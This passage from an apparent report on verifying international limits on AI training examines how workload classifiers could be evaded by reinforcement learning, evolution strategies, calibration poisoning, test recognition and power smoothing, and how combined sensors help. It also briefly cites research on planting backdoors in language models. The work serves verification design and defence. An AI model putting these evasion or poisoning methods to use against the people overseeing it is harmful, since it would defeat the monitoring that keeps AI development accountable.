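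Both 2026 classifiers are closed-set forests that label each workload as training, inference or other computing. The last two are permitted, so an unfamiliar training method passes if it is labeled as either one.

An open-set classifier can also answer that an input belongs to none of the classes it knows. Researchers call the region far from all the training examples open space, and they measure how much of it a classifier claims to recognise:

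R_O = (open space assigned to known classes) / (all space assigned to known classes).

This quantity is the open space risk, R_O. A builder can shrink it by drawing tighter boundaries around the known examples, but this also rejects more ordinary variation. The builder therefore minimises R_O + λR_ε, where R_ε is the error on the training data and λ sets how much that error matters. *Open Set Recognition for Random Forest* (2024) applies this trade-off to forests. Nobody can measure the risk from unknown classes directly, because the builder has no examples of them. In a treaty, the choice of λ would be partly political, since it would determine how often honest operators have to explain themselves.

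### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems, a program scores the attempts, called rollouts, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers use it to teach models to reason. Generating rollouts is inference. The model changes with every update, so the software has to keep generating new rollouts.

Rollouts can take up most of the computing. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes how an open 32-billion-weight reasoning model was trained using 8 servers for training and 20 for inference. The training servers spent 75% of their time waiting for data, so a five-second recording of a randomly chosen chip would have captured training about 7% of the time. The developers estimate that inference used about five times as much chip time as training, and about 14 times as much in another set-up.

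The share of training time spent generating answers varies a good deal, mostly with the length of the answers. *SRT* (2026) measured an average of 65% across four algorithms on a model with 1.5 billion weights. *SortedRL* (2026) reports up to 70% when answers can run to 16,000 tokens. In the short first stage of *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), generation took 37% of the time for a model with 8 billion weights and 23% for one with 30 billion. In a second stage with longer answers, it took 81% and 87%.

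Reinforcement learning is therefore already a kind of diluted training. Rahman and Tajdari's dilution disguise mixed in 2 to 20 times as much inference as training, and the Olmo 3 ratios fall in roughly the same range. Their evader added the inference only to hide the training, but reinforcement learning needs it anyway, so a state that interleaved inference and training on the same chips might lose almost no throughput.

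The dilution has limits. In the second stage of *CantoneseLLM v2*, one step of the larger model took a median of 889 seconds, including 770 seconds of generation. About 26 of the roughly 30 half-minute windows in that step would show only inference. If the classifier recognised the other four as training, it would flag 13% of windows, well above its 3.1% false-alarm rate. A verifier who watched every chip for a day should notice an undisguised run of this kind.

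Rollouts also differ from ordinary serving, though they use the same software. A batch of attempts starts together, most finish early, and a few long ones leave chips idle until the batch ends. The software then sends the chips new weights and starts again. Preparing for generation, which includes this transfer, took 15% of the time for the smaller model in the first stage of *CantoneseLLM v2*. A detector could look for this cycle, but a state could blur it by overlapping batches or adding customers' requests. Neither published reference set contains reinforcement learning, so nobody knows how the classifiers would label it. Gargiulo and Kulp's set also contains no text generation, which is most of the rollout chips' work.

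Even correct labels could mislead the verifier. In the Olmo 3 arrangement, a perfect classifier would label 20 of the 28 servers as running inference, and a verifier adding up chip-hours would count 71% of the run as permitted. The treaty would have to say whether rollouts count towards the training limit, and the verifier would have to trace which rollouts fed which training run. Scher and Thiergart warned of a version of this problem in 2024, when they wrote that generating training data might come to use more compute than the weight updates.

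### Training without a backward pass

Some methods improve a model without calculating gradients. Zeroth-order methods change the weights slightly, run the model, and see whether its score went up or down. Evolution strategies do this with many altered copies at once. Each copy n gets its own random noise ε_n, and the software turns its score into a normalised reward r̂_n. The next weights are

θ_t = θ_{t−1} + α · (1/N) · Σ r̂_n ε_n,

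where N is the number of copies and α sets the size of the step. Noise that raised the score pulls the weights in its direction, and noise that lowered it pushes them away.

Training with evolution strategies removes most of what the classifiers look for. Each copy of the model runs only forward passes, so the chips don't have to store intermediate results for a backward pass. They don't have to exchange gradients either. If they generate the noise from shared random seeds, they only have to share the scores. With 1,000 copies and four bytes per score, that is about 4 KB per update, compared with 16 GB for the gradients of a model with 8 billion weights. The limits on network traffic that Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested would not restrict training this way.

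Evolution strategies also weaken Rahman and Tajdari's argument from physics. The threefold energy use comes from backpropagation, the standard way to calculate gradients, and evolution strategies update the weights without it. They do need many forward passes for each update, so a limit on total computing would still restrict them even if a classifier missed them. Altering the weights for each copy might also leave a trace like the optimiser's. Neither study recorded any examples of this kind of training.

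How much this matters depends on what evolution strategies can achieve. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) reported the first successful use of the method to fine-tune all the weights of language models with billions of parameters, and presented it as an alternative to reinforcement learning. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) describes their results as competitive with reinforcement learning in many domains. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses evolution strategies because standard backpropagation can't handle its goal, which is to match a model's answer to a separate statement about what it knows. Researchers therefore have reasons to use the method that are unrelated to evasion.

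*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) finds that pretraining a model from scratch takes very large numbers of copies, which rules out the simplest zeroth-order methods. Its method can run a separate copy for each request an inference server handles at once, without slowing text generation. That makes large numbers of copies more practical, but does not come close to showing that a state could train a frontier model this way. The missing methods are therefore a real gap for a treaty that restricts fine-tuning, but so far a mostly hypothetical one for a treaty that restricts only large pretraining runs.

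### Changing few weights, or synchronising rarely

Partial-weight training keeps the backward pass but shrinks the optimiser update. LoRA is the best-known example and is in both reference sets, yet its diluted form was the hardest disguise to detect in both studies. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that LoRA limits what the model can learn, and call for tests of disguises without that limit.

Other methods change even less of the model. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) trains a small model to suggest ideas to a large one whose weights stay fixed. To score the small model's suggestions for one problem, the researchers generated 1,024 answers with the large model and had a judge assess each one before they calculated any gradients. Almost all the computing was ordinary inference on a fixed model. The combined system still improved, so a treaty that defines training by changes to a large model's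 weights would not cover this method.

Rare synchronisation keeps the backward pass and the full update but removes most of the traffic between groups of chips. It also removes the regular swing in power that comes from pausing to pool gradients at every step. Standard training of a 405-billion-weight model needs about 131 GB a second in each direction between groups of 128 chips. Scher and Thiergart estimated that this could fall to about 13 MB a second, assuming that groups synchronise 100 times less often and compress what they send 100-fold.

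They call this estimate rough. The experiments on infrequent synchronisation used models with at most 7 billion weights, and the compression result came from fine-tuning. In one synchronisation experiment, a model with 1.1 billion weights did slightly worse than with standard training when groups synchronised every 125 steps, and worse still when they synchronised every 500. Sarbakysh and Moskvin, whose own low-communication run cut traffic a hundredfold, call the gap between training and inference traffic a "currently-true assumption". A classifier that reads each chip's own signals should be less affected, because the chips still run ordinary training between synchronisations.

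### What a held-out-strategy test simulates

The held-out-strategy test simulates an adversary who invents a disguise that nobody has catalogued, and a low score on it is good evidence of a weakness. But the same designers created the held-out family and the other families, using the same software library and the same chips. In both studies, every strategy reschedules, shrinks or surrounds ordinary backpropagation. The test therefore estimates how well a classifier would do against another disguise from the same designers, while a state with its own engineers could start from a different algorithm.

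A closer simulation would hold out training algorithms. The builders would train the classifier only on backpropagation with fixed data, then test it on reinforcement learning and evolution strategies, at first without disguising the workloads. Gargiulo and Kulp found that a new strategy was harder for their classifier than a new model, which is some reason to expect that a new algorithm would be harder still.

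Even this test could cover only published algorithms, and a state could develop others in secret. Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models each needed less computing than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. Scher considers clusters that small effectively undetectable, and suggests that a treaty might ban research on decentralised training because that research would weaken verification. A ban could slow the appearance of new methods, but it would also deprive verifiers of public papers they could use to build examples.

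### Flagging training or flagging the unfamiliar

The 2026 classifiers permit any workload that doesn't look like training, so a training method missing from the reference set passes without an alarm. Scher and Thiergart suggest using approved signatures, which an inspector records after reading a permitted job's code. This approach would flag any workload whose chip readings match no approved signature. Inspectors would then read the code again and either report a violation or approve the new job.

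*Towards Open World Recognition* (2014) describes a similar process, in which a system detects unfamiliar inputs, gets someone to label them, and learns the new classes. Here the inspectors supply the labels. Scher and Thiergart expect chip-level measurements to stop working if training methods change enough, but they expect reading the code to remain useful. An approved-signature list combines chip-level measurements with code reading, and its builders don't need to anticipate every form of training.

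The first problem is false alarms from honest changes. Scher and Thiergart expect a few popular models to account for much of a country's inference, which would keep the list short. They don't know how stable signatures are, or whether the same model would need separate entries for 128 chips and for 16. Suppose a state runs 50 approved jobs and updates the model or its software in each one every month. If each review takes two inspectors three days, the reviews take 300 inspector-days a month, or about 15 full-time inspectors. If each job also needs four entries for different cluster sizes, they take 60 inspectors. These figures are invented, but the number of inspectors needed grows in proportion to the number of entries.

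A verifier could ignore small mismatches if they added up to too little computing for a violation. At a site with 10,000 chips that each sustain 10¹⁵ operations a second, the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations is 0.3% of the roughly 3 × 10²⁶ the chips can do in a year. Kimpson's signature check flagged 0.6% of honest text generation on a different day, which is twice that share. Inspectors at such a site would have to explain most mismatches rather than ignore them.

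The second drawback is that reading the code may reveal a model's design. Scher and Thiergart compare the sensitivity of such information to that of the location of nuclear weapons. An honest state with an unusual new method would be the most likely to trigger a review and would have the most to lose from it. Scher and Thiergart suggest showing inspectors the code while it runs on harmless inputs, and having inspectors live on site with restricted contact with home. If AI is moving fast, the secrets might be out of date within months or a couple of years. Inspectors would also have to verify that the code they read is the code the chips are running. Scher proposes that an AI system read the code and report only whether it breaks the rules, but both sides would have to trust that it reviews everything and that nobody can trick it.

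The approved-signature rule also has a gap. Scher and Thiergart expect signatures to reveal little about the data, so a model answering questions about sports would look the same as one answering questions about cybersecurity. The same property would help hide rollouts. A state with approval to run a model could generate rollouts on an identically built copy, and the readings might match except for batching and weight transfers. Evolution strategies could pass the same way, because an altered copy of a model does the same arithmetic as the original. To close this gap, the verifier would have to confirm that the weights stay fixed and find out where the outputs go. Scher lists restricting chips to approved models as a possible mechanism but notes that current chips and software make it hard to prove which model is running.

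## Calibration data supplied by the inspected state

To approve a job's signature, an inspector has to record the job at the state's own site, where the state controls what its chips do during the recording. The same problem affects any classifier that a verifier adjusts to a site using calibration data, which are measurements of normal operation used to set alarm thresholds. These data reduce false alarms, because honest sites differ in their chips, cooling and software, and honest work changes from day to day. But the more readings a verifier takes from a site, the more chances the state has to influence the thresholds.

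A state can corrupt the calibration without tampering with the sensor. It can run disguised training during the calibration period, so that the verifier records it as normal. Security researchers call this baseline poisoning. It can also run only permitted work but make it more erratic than usual, which widens the range of readings the verifier will accept. Or it can learn to recognise when the verifier is measuring, and behave differently the rest of the time.

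### How a few readings move a threshold

Suppose honest readings at a site average 100 with a standard deviation of 5, and the verifier sets the alarm three standard deviations above the average, at 115. The state then arranges for a tenth of the samples to read 114. None of them raises an alarm. When the verifier recalculates, the average has risen to 101.4 and the standard deviation to

√(0.9 × 5² + 0.9 × 0.1 × 14²) ≈ 6.3,

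so the new threshold is 101.4 + 3 × 6.3, or about 120. A training run whose readings average 118, with the same spread as honest work, would have crossed the old threshold 73% of the time. It crosses the new one 32% of the time.

The state can repeat the trick. If it places a tenth of the next samples just under 120, the threshold rises to about 125, and two more rounds take it past 130. The threshold keeps rising with each round because a group that makes up a share f of the samples can lie at most √((1 − f)/f) standard deviations above the overall average. For a tenth of the samples that limit is three, however extreme their readings. In a first calibration, with no earlier threshold to filter the data, the state could therefore place a tenth of the samples at any value without setting off a three-deviation alarm.

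Some thresholds depend on even fewer readings. Gargiulo and Kulp's rescue rule scores the dip in current during a weight update from 0 (no dip) to 1. They set the threshold just high enough that the rule relabeled none of their 420 recordings of permitted work, which put it between 0.32 and 0.47, depending on the version of the classifier. Diluted LoRA typically scored about 0.68. A single permitted recording with a score of 0.7 would have pushed the threshold above that, and the rule would have missed more than half of the diluted LoRA runs. Gargiulo and Kulp made all the recordings themselves, so this does not undermine their result, but a verifier who copied the procedure with recordings from the inspected state would be relying on the state not to include even one such recording.

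Rahman and Tajdari measured an example of a contaminated baseline, although they were not studying poisoning. They compared the power a graphics card reported with the power its desktop computer drew from the wall. Across 13 honest workloads, each extra watt the card reported corresponded to 0.97 extra watts at the wall. When they added 36 disguised workloads, the figure rose to 1.50 because several disguises kept the computer's main processor busy.

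Suppose a verifier raised an alarm whenever wall power exceeded the fitted line by three times the line's typical error. At a reported chip power of 200 watts, the alarm threshold would be about 384 watts with the honest data and about 529 watts with the mixed data. The disguises that loaded the main processor drew 180 to 230 watts more than the chip reported, or 380 to 430 watts in total. Nearly all of them would exceed the honest-data threshold, and none would exceed the mixed-data one. This is an extreme case, since disguised runs supplied 73% of the readings in the mixed data.

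### Poisoning a network detector slowly

*ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) measures how well baseline poisoning works against a detector that watches an internet backbone for sudden floods of traffic. The detector uses principal component analysis to find the few patterns that account for most of the variation in traffic across the network's links. It treats traffic that fits these patterns as normal and raises an alarm when too much doesn't fit. An attacker who plans to flood one route can first send varying amounts of extra traffic, called chaff, along it. When the operator next retrains the detector, the variation on that route becomes part of a normal pattern, and the flood no longer stands out.

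A detector trained on one week of traffic from Abilene, an American research network, missed 3.67% of simulated floods in the following week when the training data had not been poisoned. An attacker who could see only the traffic entering his own route, and who added enough junk traffic during the training week to raise average traffic on the route's links by 10%, got 28% of floods past the detector. An attacker who knew the traffic on every link, including future traffic, got 38% past with the same amount of junk traffic and about 90% past with three times as much.

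Rubinstein and colleagues called this all-knowing attacker unrealistic and included it to find the limits of the method. But it is the right model for an inspected state, because the state schedules all the work at its site. The state can also delay or cancel work, whereas the attackers in the study could only add traffic.

Poisoning the detector over several weeks took less chaff than poisoning it in one. The operator retrained the detector each week on the previous week's traffic, after throwing out any readings the detector had flagged. When the attacker raised traffic by 5% a week, the detector missed half of all floods after three weeks. Reaching that miss rate in a single week took an increase of about 18%. Throwing out flagged readings hardly helped, because the detector flagged only about 5% of the chaff at the slower rates of increase.

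These slow attacks ran on synthetic traffic with no week-to-week trend, because the real traffic changed so much that the detector worked inconsistently even without an attacker. Such changes also make defense harder, since a detector that has to adapt to legitimate changes in traffic cannot easily distinguish them from slow poisoning.

### Why the share of honest data matters

In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov studied poisoning attacks on a detector that keeps a running average of recent data as the centre of normal behaviour and flags anything too far from it. They found that poisoning succeeds if the attacker is unconstrained, but that limiting the attacker's share of the data or the false-alarm rate can make it arbitrarily difficult.

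A simplified version shows why the share matters. Suppose the detector accepts readings within a distance r of the centre, and the attacker supplies a share ν of them, always at the edge of the accepted range. His readings push the centre away from its honest position, and the honest readings pull it back. The two forces balance when the centre has moved by

D = r × ν / (1 − ν).

An attacker who supplies 10% of the data can move the centre by 0.11r, one who supplies 50% can move it by r, and one who supplies 90% can move it by 9r. An attacker who supplies all of the data, as a state does when it supplies its own calibration data, can move the centre without limit. By contrast, someone attacking an internet backbone controls only a small part of the traffic.

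A limit on false alarms protects a network operator because shifting the detector's centre makes honest traffic look abnormal, and the operator notices the alarms. An inspected state can avoid these alarms by changing its permitted work along with its poisoned readings.

For some attacks, the number of poisoned samples matters more than their share. In 2025 Souly, Rando and colleagues reported that 250 malicious documents could plant a backdoor (a hidden response to a trigger phrase) in language models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, although the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest. A backdoor can work without shifting any average, because the model only has to learn one rare pattern that nothing in the clean data contradicts.

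Nobody has tried this on a workload classifier, but it might work on Rahman and Tajdari's forest, whose trees can keep dividing the data until a group contains as few as two windows. If a verifier retrained the forest on a state's recordings, a small cluster of unusual windows labelled as permitted could lead it to classify similar signals as permitted. *Adversarial Anomaly Detection*, a dissertation on detectors of several common types, estimates the minimum number of poisoned samples an attacker would need to hide an attack. A verifier could publish this minimum for its own calibration procedure, and for a threshold like the one in the rescue rule it would be a single sample.

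### Volkswagen and the recognisable test

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test. When the steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure matched the test procedure, the car ran its full emissions controls. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

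The official test was accurate, but it was public and always the same, so a car's software could recognise it. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by fitting portable instruments to cars and driving them on ordinary roads. This worked because the software could not detect that the cars were being tested.

An inspected state could recognise a calibration period from the date in the treaty schedule, the arrival of inspectors, or reference jobs that always look the same. Unlike Volkswagen, which made its cars run cleaner during emissions tests, the state would gain by making its permitted work look more like training during calibration, because quiet behaviour would tighten the threshold. A verifier can avoid these cues by recording continuously and choosing at random, after the fact, which periods to use for calibration. To bias the calibration, the state would then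 have to keep its permitted work erratic all the time, which would reduce its throughput.

The verifier could also compare announced and unannounced measurements, as the West Virginia researchers in effect did. But honest measurements can also vary widely, which makes cheating harder to detect. A car that emits 40 times the limit is easy to catch, but Kimpson's signature check flagged nearly three times as many windows on new days as on the day it had learned from, even though nobody had cheated.

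### Calibrating at a rival's test site

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1974, limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Each side estimated the size of the other's explosions from the strength of distant seismic waves, using a formula fitted to explosions of known size. The Americans had fitted theirs mainly to explosions in Nevada, where the hot rock deep underground weakens seismic waves. The main Soviet test site, at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, sits on older, colder rock that transmits them well. An explosion there could look two or three times as large as one of the same size in Nevada. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of probable violations, but many seismologists thought geology explained the large readings.

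As a remedy, the treaty's original protocol required each side to declare the size of two past explosions in each geologically distinct test area so that the other could calibrate its formula. The verifier would have depended on calibration data from the state it was checking. If the Soviet Union had declared explosions a third smaller than they were, a later 225-kiloton test would have looked like a legal 150-kiloton one. The exchange had to wait for ratification, which took until 1990.

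The two governments resolved the dispute by letting each side measure an explosion at the other's test site, in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. The Americans buried a cable close to the bomb and calculated the size of the explosion from how fast the shock wave crushed the cable, without relying on distant seismic waves. Seismic stations recorded the same explosions, so each side could link a seismic reading to a size it had measured itself. The results supported the geological explanation, and a new protocol gave each side the right to measure the other's larger tests on site. The treaty entered into force in December 1990.

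A verifier could calibrate a classifier much as seismic measurements were calibrated at Semipalatinsk, by using its own instruments at the state's site to measure a training run of known size. The seismic calibration remained useful because the rock did not change. A state can change a data centre's clock speeds, software and cooling in an afternoon, so the verifier would have to repeat the measurement often and without warning.

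### Remedies

Robust statistics are the easiest remedy to apply. Rubinstein and colleagues' defence, ANTIDOTE, replaces averages with medians, which a few extreme values barely move. It measures spread by the typical distance from the median and sets the alarm using a distribution that allows for occasional large values. They report that it protected nearly all of the network's routes and did about as well as the original detector on unpoisoned data.

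The table shows the same idea for the site where honest readings average 100. The median-based threshold is three robust standard deviations above the median.

| Samples the state places | Threshold from average and standard deviation | Threshold from medians |
|---|---|---|
| None | 115 | 115 |
| 10% at 114 | 120 | 118 |
| 10% at 140 | 143 | 118 |
| 30% at 114 | 127 | 130 |
| 30% at 140 | 168 | 130 |

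Medians prevent a few extreme readings from moving the threshold far. They do worse than averages against many moderate readings, as the fourth row shows, and they fail completely when manipulated readings make up more than half the data. A state that supplies all the calibration data can choose which of these cases the verifier faces, so robust statistics such as medians help only if someone else supplies most of the data.

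The verifier can supply data itself by running reference jobs on the state's chips. If these jobs provided 90% of the calibration data, the formula above would limit the shift to 0.11r. Running them on a tenth of the chips for three days a month would use 1% of the site's capacity. But the state still operates the machines and could alter the readings by changing clock speeds or running other work alongside. The reference jobs might also look quite different from the state's own jobs, in which case the state's jobs would raise false alarms.

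Scher and Thiergart suggest two ways to get data on the state's real work. The temporary code access they propose for approving signatures would also yield recordings of the site's actual jobs, with labels that the state did not supply. The verifier could also re-run some of the declared jobs in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak secrets, though Scher and Thiergart think such a facility would be hard to set up. Code access seems more practical, despite the loss of privacy.

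A verifier may be able to do without calibration data from the inspected site. Rahman and Tajdari trained their classifier on eight of nine chip models and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each model. It was at least 99.4% accurate every time, and they conclude that a regulator could use one classifier everywhere. But the same team wrote all the workloads, so the test did not vary the operators and varied the software little. Data from other sites are still a useful check. If one site needs a much looser threshold than others with the same chips, the verifier should ask why. A state could loosen the thresholds at all its sites equally, so the comparison should include sites in other countries.

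The verifier can also freeze the baseline, which stops the slow poisoning that worked against the network detector, including any that arrives through later updates to the classifier. Freezing does not remove poison already in the data. It also turns every honest change in the state's work into false alarms, so pressure to recalibrate would grow. One compromise is to let site data tighten a threshold automatically but loosen it only after an inspector has found the cause of the new readings. That check would take as much staff and sacrifice as much secrecy as approving a new signature.

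## Combining power, network and on-chip signals

A state that can fool one instrument still has to fool any others the verifier has installed. A verifier could read telemetry from the chips, meter the building's power supply and record the traffic between servers. Baker and colleagues call on-chip features, network taps and analogue sensors "largely independent" layers, and say that each could eventually verify compliance alone. They also say that researchers have little clarity about how to combine the layers.

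The layers are independent in that the verifier trusts different hardware for each. A backdoor in a chip's firmware can falsify the chip's telemetry but cannot change the reading of a meter on the power cable. The layers may still miss the same disguises, because a state that reschedules its training changes the work that all of them measure.

### Any, all, or one classifier

Suppose a verifier has three detectors, each of which catches 60% of disguised runs and raises a false alarm on 1% of permitted ones. The verifier could raise an alarm if any detector fires, or only if all three do. If the detectors' errors are independent, all three miss a disguised run 6.4% of the time (0.4³), so the any-fires rule catches 93.6%. Its false-alarm rate is about 3% (1 − 0.99³).

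| Rule | Detection if misses are independent | Detection if the same runs fool all three | False alarms, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any detector fires | 93.6% | 60% | 3% |
| At least two fire | 64.8% | 60% | 0.03% |
| All three fire | 21.6% | 60% | 0.0001% |

If one disguise evades all three detectors together, the any-fires rule still catches only 60% and triples the false alarms. The 93.6% figure also slightly overstates the gain from combining detectors, because a single detector with its threshold loosened to allow 3% false alarms would catch more than 60% too.

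Requiring all three detectors to fire before raising an alarm is a poor choice against an adaptive adversary, because the state only has to evade the weakest one. If any one detector can raise the alarm, the state has to evade all three, but there are more false alarms. How many a verifier can tolerate depends on what an alarm triggers.

A third option is one classifier that takes all the signals as input. It can detect suspicious combinations of readings that look harmless separately. A desktop computer drawing 400 watts at the wall is normal if its graphics card reports 320 watts, but odd if the card reports 200. However, such a classifier needs examples of disguised training recorded on every channel at once. Reassuring readings on one channel can also outweigh a suspicious reading on another, which cannot happen if the verifier requires only one detector to fire.

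### How much the misses overlap

The detectors' separate detection rates are a poor guide to how well they work together. A verifier needs to know how often the second detector misses runs that the first missed, and how often the third misses runs that both missed. If the first detector misses 40% of runs, and those two rates are 80% and 90% instead of 40%, the chance that a run escapes all three is 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 29%, so flagging a run when any detector fires catches 71%.

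A state that can test disguises in private will look for one that every detector misses. If a single detector catches 60% of disguises, six independent trials give the state a 95% chance of finding one that passes. With three such detectors whose misses are independent, it needs 46 trials for the same chance. That many trials would still be easy to run on one chip, but gradient traffic and the power rhythm of a large run appear only when many chips train together. Making the state run larger trials may help the verifier more than making it run 40 extra ones.

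Baseline poisoning can also make detectors fail together, because the detectors for every sensor on site are calibrated over the same corrupted period. Kimpson measured the effect on a single channel. He added 18 windows of training to the 340 windows that set his alarm threshold, and the monitor then missed every window of a run hidden beside inference on the same chip. It raised no extra alarms on declared work, so the verifier would have had no warning.

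Different detectors can also raise false alarms on the same job. Kimpson and colleagues point out that processing a large batch of requests offline repeats the same computation and data transfers in step across many chips, and may produce a cycle like training's. Such a job could set off a power detector and a network detector at once, so the one-in-a-million false-alarm rate in the table is far too low.

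### Evasion that shows up at the wall

The best evidence that hiding one signal can expose another is Rahman and Tajdari's comparison of a desktop computer's wall power with the power its graphics card reported. The gap was 68 to 80 watts during honest AI and scientific work, but 180 to 230 watts during the four families of disguise that kept the main processor busy, which chip telemetry does not register.

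Rahman and Tajdari conclude that a system with both kinds of measurement will catch evasion that telemetry alone misses. Their data support this less strongly than it sounds, because they fitted lines to the readings but did not run a detector on wall power. Telemetry could also already handle most of the four families. In the held-out-strategy test, their hardened classifier caught three of them every time and the fourth, training diluted with inference, 87% of the time. Their list of processor-heavy disguises omits low chip use and the feedback controller, the two single-chip families that did better without access to the classifier's internals. They also did not meter the white-box disguises, including diluted LoRA.

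A wall meter would have helped more in the early rounds. The third-round disguises hid training inside inference and used a lot of processor power, and a classifier built only on honest workloads missed at least 40% of them. Building a classifier this way is more realistic for a verifier, who will have no labelled recordings of the state's disguise.

The extra processor load may also come from how the researchers happened to write their disguises. Diluting training with inference doesn't obviously require 100 extra watts of ordinary computing, and a state that knew about the meter could write more efficient code or move the work to another building. An extra 100 watts would also be harder to see on a meter measuring a whole server of data-centre chips than on one measuring a single desktop.

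The meter can also help check the card's power readings, however the workload is disguised. In honest runs, wall power rose almost watt for watt with those readings, so a state that forged them would have to keep them consistent with a meter it does not control. The current probes that Kimpson and Gargiulo and Kulp used could not make this check, because they do not register average power.

### Trading network traffic for computation

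Network limits could create a stronger link between signals. The simplest way to cut gradient traffic is to process more text between updates, but large batches yield less training progress per word than small ones because much of the text gives the optimiser redundant information.

Kimpson and colleagues use a standard formula for this effect. If each update uses B small batches, it makes a fraction B / (B + N) of the progress that an update on unlimited text would make, where N measures how much gradients vary between batches. The text needed to reach a given quality is then proportional to B + N. They measured N at about 14 for a model with 30 million weights, whose normal training used 8 batches per update. Raising B to 80 would cut traffic per word tenfold, but the training would need

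(80 + 14) / (8 + 14) ≈ 4.3

times as much text. The run would take 4.3 times as long on the same chips, and its total traffic would fall by only 57%.

The result depends heavily on N. If N were 1,000, the same change would need only 7% more text. Nobody has measured how much more text a frontier model would need in this setting. Methods such as DiLoCo may also avoid much of the increase, because the weights keep changing between exchanges.

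The same simulations show how a state could hide training from a power meter by using more computing. The strongest disguise varied the amount of work per update so widely that the one-second rhythm in the building's power disappeared. The chips stayed fully busy and processed as many words per second as before, but the model needed 93% more text to reach the same quality. Retuning the optimiser for the disguise reduced this to 81%. Another version needed 267% more text. A verifier who could also check the total computing at the site might notice the excess, though power readings alone put only a loose limit on that total.

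Disguises of this type can also reduce network traffic. The version that needed 267% more text averaged 25 batches per update instead of 8. At the same speed, its gradient traffic per hour would fall to about a third, although the longer run would exchange slightly more in total. Alarms for hourly traffic and power rhythm would therefore both be less likely to fire. Diluted LoRA, already the hardest disguise to detect on a single chip, also has few gradients to share, so it is a good candidate for evading detection on several channels.

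On-chip signals seem the most promising complement. A chip that processes more text between updates spends longer stretches on ordinary forward and backward passes, and a detector on the chip or its power cable might recognise these longer stretches. This is a guess, because neither of the 2026 classifier studies included a disguise that varied the work per update.

### Batteries and boundaries

A state could instead flatten its power draw with a battery or another energy store between the chips and the meter. The store would discharge while the chips compute and recharge while they exchange gradients. This does not reduce throughput, but the state has to buy the equipment, replace it as it wears out and lose some energy. Kimpson and colleagues did not simulate it, but they argue that a second meter on the store would reveal the training rhythm, because the store has to charge and discharge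 in time with the training to keep the building's power flat.

Smoothing power draw with an energy store is the clearest case in which hiding one signal creates another, but the verifier has to know where the store is to meter it. If it is inside the server racks, the meter has to be there too. Operators may also smooth power to protect the electricity grid, so finding a store doesn't prove that they are hiding a workload.

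Network monitoring can also cover the traffic leaving the data centre. The total volume of this traffic is a weak signal, and *How to Catch a GPU* notes that a state can disconnect the training network from the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording a cryptographic fingerprint of everything that crosses the data centre's boundary. The operator keeps the data, and the verifier later picks records at random for a secure facility to check against the declared work. If one record in a thousand is false, checking 3,200 records gives a 96% chance of finding at least one false record.

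Rescheduling the training would not defeat this check, because the state would still have to get the finished model out. Its misses are therefore more likely to be independent of a workload classifier's than those of another sensor watching the chips. But the device is still only a design, it relies on guards to stop anyone carrying a disk out, and it doesn't stop a state from using the model inside the building. Cankaya and colleagues leave taps on the internal network, which could record gradient traffic directly, to later work.

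### What happened to combined defences elsewhere

Designers of image classifiers also hoped that several weak detectors would make a strong one. In *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017), He, Wei and colleagues combined three published detectors of manipulated images and flagged an image if any of the three did. They then attacked all three at once, with full knowledge of them, and measured how much they had to change each image, called the distortion. Fooling the undefended classifier took a distortion of 0.11, and fooling the classifier and all three detectors took 0.18. This 60% larger change was still invisible to a person.

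Part of the reason is that the detectors miss some of the same inputs. He et al. also built images to fool a single detector, then tried them on the other two. The images fooled another detector between 18% and 96% of the time, depending on the pair.

Combining defences designed to cover each other's weaknesses did little better. One combination reduced the number of colours in an image to remove small changes to many pixels, and smoothed the image to remove large changes to a few. On images of handwritten digits, fooling the combination took 23% more distortion than fooling colour reduction alone. On small colour photographs, it took less. Another defence combined a general classifier with a set of specialists, and fooling all the relevant classifiers took 81% more distortion than fooling an undefended one.

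These results are a strong reason not to run several classifiers on the same signal. The rescue rule that Gargiulo and Kulp added to their forest applies the any-fires rule to a single current trace, and its gain might shrink against an attacker who knew about both the forest and the rescue rule.

The warning applies less strongly to power, network and on-chip signals together, because an operator can't choose a chip's power, the building's power and the network traffic independently. Physics and the training method link them, whereas an attacker can change any pixel of an image and all three detectors receive the altered image. A test has to establish whether those links help the verifier.

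*ATHENA* (2020) gives a more hopeful account of combined defences. It argues that weak defences can complement each other if there are enough of them and they are diverse. Each of its defences is a classifier trained on a differently transformed copy of the same images. But it finds that two or three transformations are seldom enough against every kind of attacker. A verifier may have only three or four kinds of sensor to combine.

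Biometric systems show how a combined score can fail even when its inputs come from different sensors. Some systems check both a fingerprint and a face, and designers commonly believed that an impostor would have to fake both. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017) tests this belief by giving an impostor the real user's score on one trait and leaving the other score unchanged. For example, if a system adds the two scores and accepts anyone above 1.0, an impostor who scores 0.2 on each is rejected. With a fake fingerprint that scores 0.9, the same impostor reaches 1.1 and is accepted, even though the face still scores only 0.2.

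If a workload classifier adds up evidence from several channels, a state could offset a poor disguise on the network with an excellent one for chip telemetry. The any-fires rule prevents this by requiring every channel to look normal.

A designer can also overestimate the attacker. Earlier tests assumed that fake faces and fingerprints score like the genuine user's, but *Statistical Meta-Analysis of Presentation Attacks for Secure Multibiometric Systems* (2016) found that actual fakes do not. Rules designed around that assumption could give up too much accuracy on honest users. A verifier therefore needs recordings of workloads disguised by people trying to beat the whole system, rather than assumed scores for each channel.

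### One adversary against every channel

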